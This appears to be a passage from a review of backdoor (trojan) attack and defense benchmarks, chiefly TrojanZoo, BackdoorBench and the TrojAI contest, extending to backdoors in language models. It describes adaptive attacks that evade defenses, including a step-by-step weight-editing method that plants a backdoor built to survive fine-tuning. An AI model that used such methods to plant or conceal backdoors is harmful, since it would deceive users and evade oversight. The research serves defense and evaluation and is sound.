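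The larger gap is the lack of a comparison with benign models. According to its caption, the results table covers "clean models and trojan models", and the text explains how to calculate values for both, but the table gives only the trojan ones. A tool that flagged every model would look just as good as ABS does here. This matters in practice because *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that a threshold of 2 sometimes gave Neural Cleanse very high false-positive rates. Abad and colleagues list behavior under benign conditions among the things that defense papers report too rarely.

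For trojan models, the researchers also used only the index of the true target class, which a real user would not know, so a tool was not penalized for wrongly flagging other classes. In Yao's test on a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse found the target class but also flagged 23 others.

Inspection tools also reconstruct the trigger, which can help to remove the backdoor. Pang and colleagues compared the reconstructed trigger's size with the true size of 9 pixels. They also measured the overlap between the two triggers, which is the number of pixels they share divided by the number that either one covers. Neural Cleanse's overlap was 0.89 for Reflection Backdoor but only 0.13 for IMC and zero for Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor, the two attacks it had failed to flag. It usually found a smaller trigger than the attacker's, which makes sense because it penalizes size.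 ABS produced a trigger size between 16 and 18 for every attack. Its settings include a maximum trigger size of 16, so these figures probably reflect the setting more than the backdoor.

The table compares the best-known or most effective defenses from each family. The first three result columns give the drop in attack success rate, in percentage points. The fourth gives the percentage of trigger inputs caught, and the last two give the anomaly index.

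| Attack | Manifold projection | Fine-pruning | Adversarial retraining | STRIP | Neural Cleanse | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 6.0 | 82.9 | 83.2 | 7 | 3.08 | 3.02 |
| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor | 87.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 10 | 0.04 | not applicable |
| TrojanNN | 37.4 | 86.5 | 89.6 | 13 | 2.69 | 4.16 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 78.6 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 34 | 2.48 | 4.10 |
| Targeted Backdoor | 11.0 | 38.0 | 86.2 | 27 | 2.44 | 15.55 |
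| Latent Backdoor | 42.6 | 27.6 | 90.1 | 91 | 2.12 | 2.88 |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 4.6 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 7 | 2.67 | 8.45 |
| IMC | 16.0 | 26.9 | 89.7 | 99 | 1.66 | 3.15 |

An attack that is strong against one defense can be weak against another. IMC survives fine-pruning and evades Neural Cleanse, but STRIP detects nearly all its inputs. BadNets evades STRIP but does not survive fine-pruning. Fine-pruning and STRIP together might therefore stop most of these attacks with little computation, though the researchers did not test that pair. The main exception would be Targeted Backdoor.

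### Attacks designed around a defense

In all these results, the attackers ignored the defense. Pang and colleagues also adapted IMC to one defense from each family: manifold projection, adversarial retraining, STRIP and ABS. The adapted attack did better against all four. With 6 × 6 triggers, its success rate against manifold projection rose by 80%, and STRIP's detection rate for its trigger inputs fell by more than 85 percentage points.

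The gain against manifold projection depends heavily on the size of the trigger. If the 80% means percentage points, ordinary IMC must have succeeded at most 20% of the time with the 6 × 6 trigger. With the 3 × 3 trigger, it still succeeded 84% of the time, so adaptation could have added at most 16 points. The STRIP result is more worrying, because IMC was one of only two attacks that STRIP had reliably detected.

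The researchers conclude that most existing defenses are "potentially evadable". They tested only four, but those included adversarial retraining and ABS, the two with the best results against ordinary attacks.

### The claim about interpretability

The abstract of the 2022 paper also reports that "exploiting model interpretability significantly improves defense robustness". The evidence is one small experiment with heatmaps. Pang and colleagues ran 100 pairs of clean and trigger inputs through a benign model and a trojan model, both trained on ImageNet pictures, and measured how much the trigger changed the heatmap. The average difference was 8.52% for the target class in the trojan model, and between 0.08% and 0.63% in the other three cases (the original class in the trojan model, and both classes in the benign one).

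That clear difference suggests that heatmaps contain a usable signal. But nobody built a detector from it, so there are no detection or false-alarm rates, and no defense that could have become more robust. The comparison also needs the same picture with and without the trigger, and a defender who had both would already know the trigger. NeuronInspect, the only tested defense that uses heatmaps, did not flag any of the attacks.

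The body of the paper makes a weaker claim than its abstract, saying only that the approach "seems promising" and that attackers might learn to deceive it. The 2020 preprint reported the same four percentages, and its abstract did not mention interpretability.

### Two experiments that appear only in the preprint

The 2022 paper leaves out two other claims about defenses from the preprint's abstract, along with the experiments behind them. One was that repairing a trojan model often creates new weaknesses. Pang and colleagues tested this with unlearning, in which the defender stamps the trigger on clean pictures, keeps their correct labels and retrains the model on them. The repair appeared to work when checked with Neural Cleanse, because the triggers it reconstructed after retraining succeeded only about 10% of the time in every class.

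ABS gave the opposite result. It had flagged only class 0, the attacker's target, before unlearning, but afterwards it flagged all ten classes, with reconstructed triggers that succeeded about 94% of the time. The result was the same whether the researchers unlearned with the original trigger or the one Neural Cleanse had recovered.

New backdoors may explain the change between the two ABS inspections, but they are not the only possible explanation. The researchers did not report what ABS finds in a benign model, or in a benign model retrained the same way. Those comparisons matter because a reconstructed trigger can succeed almost every time for a class that nobody poisoned, as *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows. In one CIFAR10 example, the trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane. The trigger sizes are also suspicious, because nearly all the triggers reconstructed after unlearning had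 a size of exactly 16.00, the maximum in ABS's settings.

The preprint also claimed that combining complementary defenses makes them much more robust. Pang and colleagues took the version of IMC they had adapted to STRIP and inspected its model with ABS, which again flagged all ten classes. They suggest that adapting to STRIP exposes the model to ABS because it has a similar effect to unlearning.

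A user would at least have known to distrust that model. But ABS could not identify the attacker's target class, because its reconstructed triggers succeeded 86% to 87% of the time for every class and all had a size of 16.00. An anomaly index based on those sizes would have shown no outlier. The attack in this test was also adapted to only one of the two defenses. The researchers had separately adapted IMC to ABS, but they did not test an attack adapted to both, which a combined defense would have to withstand.

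## 2022 to 2026: later benchmarks, tests of the findings, and backdoors in language models

### BackdoorBench and the share of poisoned data

Later in 2022, Wu, Chen and colleagues presented *BackdoorBench* at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and named TrojanZoo as the benchmark most similar to it. They tested 8 attacks against 9 defenses on four datasets and five network designs, using five poisoning ratios (the share of training images that the attacker alters) from 0.1% to 10%. This came to 8,000 runs, including 800 without any defense.

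The two collections overlap less than one would expect from their sizes. BadNets is the only attack with the same name in both. Both include the defenses fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse. Wu and colleagues also tested Activation Clustering and Spectral Signature, two filters that Pang and colleagues had implemented but not tested.

In TrojanZoo's defense tests, the defender receives a finished trojan model. Some of BackdoorBench's defenses start before training, with a dataset that someone may have poisoned, and are meant to produce a clean model from it. The number of altered pictures then matters to both attacker and defender, so Wu and colleagues made it a central part of their study.

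Without a defense, altering more pictures usually made the backdoor stronger. Against fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and plain fine-tuning, the attack success rate on CIFAR10 often rose with the share of altered pictures and then fell sharply. All three defenses retrain the model on a small set of clean pictures, though Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger first. Wu and colleagues examined one attack to find out why. With 5% of the data poisoned, the trojan model already classified 99% of those clean pictures correctly, so retraining barely changed it and the backdoor survived. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly, so retraining had more errors to fix and damaged the backdoor in the process.

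TrojanZoo's result for fine-pruning comes from one training recipe per attack, so a different share of trigger inputs might have changed it considerably.

BackdoorBench also has results relevant to TrojanZoo's claim that sanitization greatly reduces accuracy. Wu and colleagues write that most defenses weaken the backdoor without much harm to clean accuracy. Their evidence is a chart in which most results have similar clean accuracy, which supports the claim about accuracy but doesn't show that the defenses weaken the backdoor. Fine-pruning also lost little accuracy in TrojanZoo. Wu and colleagues later report that most defenses failed to remove backdoors from PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of the network that TrojanZoo used. The exception was adversarial neuron pruning, which removes neurons that react strongly to small changes in their weights.

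Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) later expanded *BackdoorBench* to 20 attacks and 32 defenses. They evaluated 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defenses, in 11,492 runs. The new version includes a score that combines the two effects of a defense:

defense effectiveness rate = (drop in attack success rate − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

Both drops are fractions, and a negative drop counts as zero. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1. On TrojanZoo's figures for BadNets, fine-pruning scores about 0.91, adversarial retraining about 0.86, and manifold projection just under 0.5, slightly worse than no defense. The formula weights a point of clean accuracy and a point of attack success equally, which will not suit every user.

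Most defenses in the 2024 study removed BadNets easily. They did much worse against Blended, another attack from 2017, which mixes a faint trigger into the whole picture. Most also scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet, a set with 200 classes, than on the three easier datasets. TrojanZoo's main defense tests used only CIFAR10, so they probably overstate how well the defenses work.

The two projects' findings on network design partly agree. Pang and colleagues had found ResNet18 more vulnerable than VGG13 and suspected that its shortcut connections were the reason. Wu and colleagues also found a VGG network generally harder to attack than networks with shortcut connections, using three attacks whose triggers vary from picture to picture. But BadNets worked especially well on the VGG network, so a design's resistance may depend on the attack.

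Abad and colleagues tested defenses on datasets as large as the full 1,000-class ImageNet, where nearly every defense either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. The exception was Metasift, which screens the data before training. It held the attack success rate to about 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. But on CIFAR-100, an easier dataset, it left models with only about 12% clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings, so tuning might have improved some results.

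They also retested Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors. The detectors caught BadNets on several network designs but missed Narcissus, an attack that alters pictures but keeps their labels correct. This fits TrojanZoo's finding that Neural Cleanse catches simple patches but misses some attacks that are more sophisticated.

### TrojAI's blind tests

A researcher using an open platform can see the attack, the trojan model and the correct answer. That makes failures easy to study, but it also lets the researcher adjust a defense until it passes. TrojAI, the US contest program, was set up to prevent this. According to IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that ran it, teams developed detectors on specially made datasets and saw their scores on a public leaderboard.

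The program began in 2020, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) published its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2026. Teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, and the organizers ran them on models they had kept secret. Some of those models contained types of trigger the teams had not seen.

Even so, detectors often learned features specific to one contest round. Many still worked when the network architecture changed but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate or the number of training epochs. Veldanda and Garg had found the same sensitivity in fine-pruning in 2020.

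Reese and colleagues describe two main ways to detect a backdoor in a finished model. The first, trigger inversion, reconstructs the trigger from the model, as Neural Cleanse and ABS do. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as models grew. This supports TrojanZoo's results, in which trigger-inversion tools did best among the model inspectors. The second, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models, but it works less well on large ones and needs other models for comparison. Pang and colleagues tested no defenses of this kind.

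The contests also showed why it matters that TrojanZoo's inspection table includes no benign models. Benign models often learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit such a "natural trojan" much like a planted one. Detectors often flagged these natural trojans, and false alarms remained a problem throughout the program.

Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from a single team, which gives some support to the claim in TrojanZoo's preprint that complementary defenses help each other. However, the gains did not always carry over to data the organizers had held back. Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be sure that nothing is left.

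### Attackers who know the defense

Pang and colleagues adapted one attack to four defenses and concluded that attackers could probably evade most defenses. Most later tests support that conclusion.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin presented *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* at the same conference as BackdoorBench. Their attacker plants the backdoor by editing the weights of a trained model, without any further training. The attacker first finds neurons that barely affect accuracy by switching neurons off and measuring the change. The attacker then increases the weights leading into some of these neurons until the neurons respond very differently to clean and trigger inputs, and finally strengthens their connection to the target class.

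The attacker also adds a constant that keeps the chosen neurons close to zero on clean pictures, which helps the backdoor survive fine-tuning. Training adjusts a weight according to the signal passing through it, so fine-tuning on clean pictures leaves these neurons' weights almost unchanged. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on four datasets and reduced accuracy by about 3%.

Hong and colleagues argue that there will never be a complete defense, because an attacker who knows the defense can edit the weights to get around it. They compare the problem to finding malicious code in a compiled program, though this analogy doesn't prove their claim. They therefore propose that whoever trains a model should supply a cryptographic proof that the training ran as agreed.

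*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested adaptive attacks on seven defenses for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and each contributes updates from its own data. The tests used CIFAR10, ResNet18 and 20 participants. One or two malicious participants were enough to break most of the defenses. Breaking the toughest defense took four, and with eight the attack success rate was close to 100%. The attacker had full information about the defense, which is a worst case. Combined defenses can also fail, because they often join methods of the same type, which leave the same gap open.

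Pang and colleagues had beaten STRIP with an adapted attack, and *TED-LaST* (2025) describes the same weakness. According to the paper, attackers can make the model's predictions on blended trigger inputs look as uncertain as those on clean ones. The paper also describes STRIP as effective against standard attacks, but in TrojanZoo's tests it missed most trigger inputs for six of the eight attacks.

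One counterexample is the defense in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), which gives the network an extra branch during training to absorb the backdoor. The defense relies on networks usually learning poisoned pictures faster than clean ones, and its developers tested it against an attack they designed to slow this learning down. Without the defense, the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time. With it, the attack never succeeded and clean accuracy rose from 88.2% to 94.5%. But the developers tested their own defense, on CIFAR10 and ResNet18, and it only helps someone who controls the training, not a user who downloads a finished model.

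Researchers now consider adaptive attackers more often than Pang and colleagues' complaint suggests. Of the 183 defense papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, about 58% considered them (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Abad and colleagues also write that such tests almost never happen, which contradicts their own count.

### Interpretability tools as backdoor detectors

TrojanZoo's claim that interpretability makes defenses more robust was based on a small heatmap experiment. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a much more direct test in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 backdoors in a network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The triggers were patches such as a smiley face, visual styles applied to the whole picture, or ordinary objects such as a fork.

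Researchers gave 16 heatmap tools pictures that already contained a patch trigger and checked whether the tools highlighted it. Most struggled to do better than a simple edge detector. A real defender would be worse off because they would have no pictures with the trigger.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine tools that a defender can use without having seen the trigger. The tools generate pictures of what a model responds to. The researchers showed these pictures to 1,000 people and asked them to choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers. People did best when they saw the output of all nine tools at once, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

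TABOR was among the worst tools in this test, although in TrojanZoo it had flagged six of the eight attacks on average. The tasks were different, and a tool can detect that a class is suspicious without producing a picture that a person can recognize. The triggers in this test were also much larger patches, at 64 by 64 pixels or about 8% of the picture, and TABOR's developers had already reported trouble with large triggers.

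A TrojAI team later built a tool called FEUD, which reconstructs a trigger, describes it in words and then uses an image generator to make it clearer. FEUD came second in a 2024 competition based on the same backdoors. On average, people recognized the 12 publicly known triggers in its images about 45% of the time, with rates of 92% for the clownfish and 3% for the apple.

The strongest evidence for interpretability comes from language models. Reese and colleagues report a test of linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on 40 trojan models. For each backdoor, the testers computed the model's average activity with the backdoor active and with it inactive, and took the difference as a direction. They then scored each new input by how far the model's activity on it lay along that direction.

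They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random input with an active backdoor a higher score than a random input without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

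A probe might have learned only to recognize the trigger's last word, so the testers added that word to the clean inputs too. The best probes still performed just as well. However, the testers needed examples of the trigger to build the probes, and Pang and colleagues' heatmap experiment had the same limitation. Both experiments show that a backdoor leaves a clear trace inside the model, which is useful for research, but a defender who does not know the trigger still has to find that trace.

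### Use and upkeep of the code

Pang and colleagues planned to extend TrojanZoo to language, but in November 2025 its project page still described a platform for image classification, with no language package. The repository also contains code for two of the group's 2020 papers, one that introduced IMC and another, *AdvMind*, about inferring an attacker's intent.

As of February 2026, Pang and colleagues were offering version 2.0.3 of TrojanZoo. They had uploaded it with Python 3.11.6, which came out in October 2023, so they maintained the code for at least a year after the conference.

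By then, BackdoorBench was an alternative to TrojanZoo. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) used BackdoorBench's toolkit for 122,236 experiments on 16 defenses. The study tested defenders with three amounts of data, a factor missing from TrojanZoo's list of settings. Wu and colleagues had originally contrasted BackdoorBench's simple functions with TrojanZoo's classes, but by 2024 they had organized their own methods into classes too.

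### Backdoors in language models

Many of TrojanZoo's defenses depend on features of image classifiers that language models lack. Neural Cleanse, for example, compares patches across all classes, but a language model writes free text, so there is no short list of classes to search. The attacker may also want a type of behavior, such as writing insecure code, rather than a fixed answer.

Searching for a trigger is also different in a language model. A program can improve a patch of pixels through many tiny changes, but it cannot change a word slightly. PICCOLO, a TrojAI tool, makes small changes possible by representing words as adjustable numbers during the search. It still relies on the trigger being a particular word or phrase, whereas an attacker could use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

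Reese and colleagues conclude that language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", although in a 2024 round of their contest on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated trojan models from benign ones perfectly. But the triggers and responses in that round were fixed phrases, and the organizers only admitted backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time.

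The organizers then tried the same four detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors had made little difference. Twelve models are a small sample, but the result matters because an attacker who can try a trigger many times does not need it to work every time. TrojanZoo's main defense tests included only strong backdoors, so they don't show how the defenses handle weaker ones.

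Newer benchmarks such as *ELBA-Bench* (2025) are designed for language models from the start. TrojAI ended before its teams could test reasoning models, models with more than about seven billion parameters, or AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. In November 2026, Microsoft published work on backdoors in these agents.
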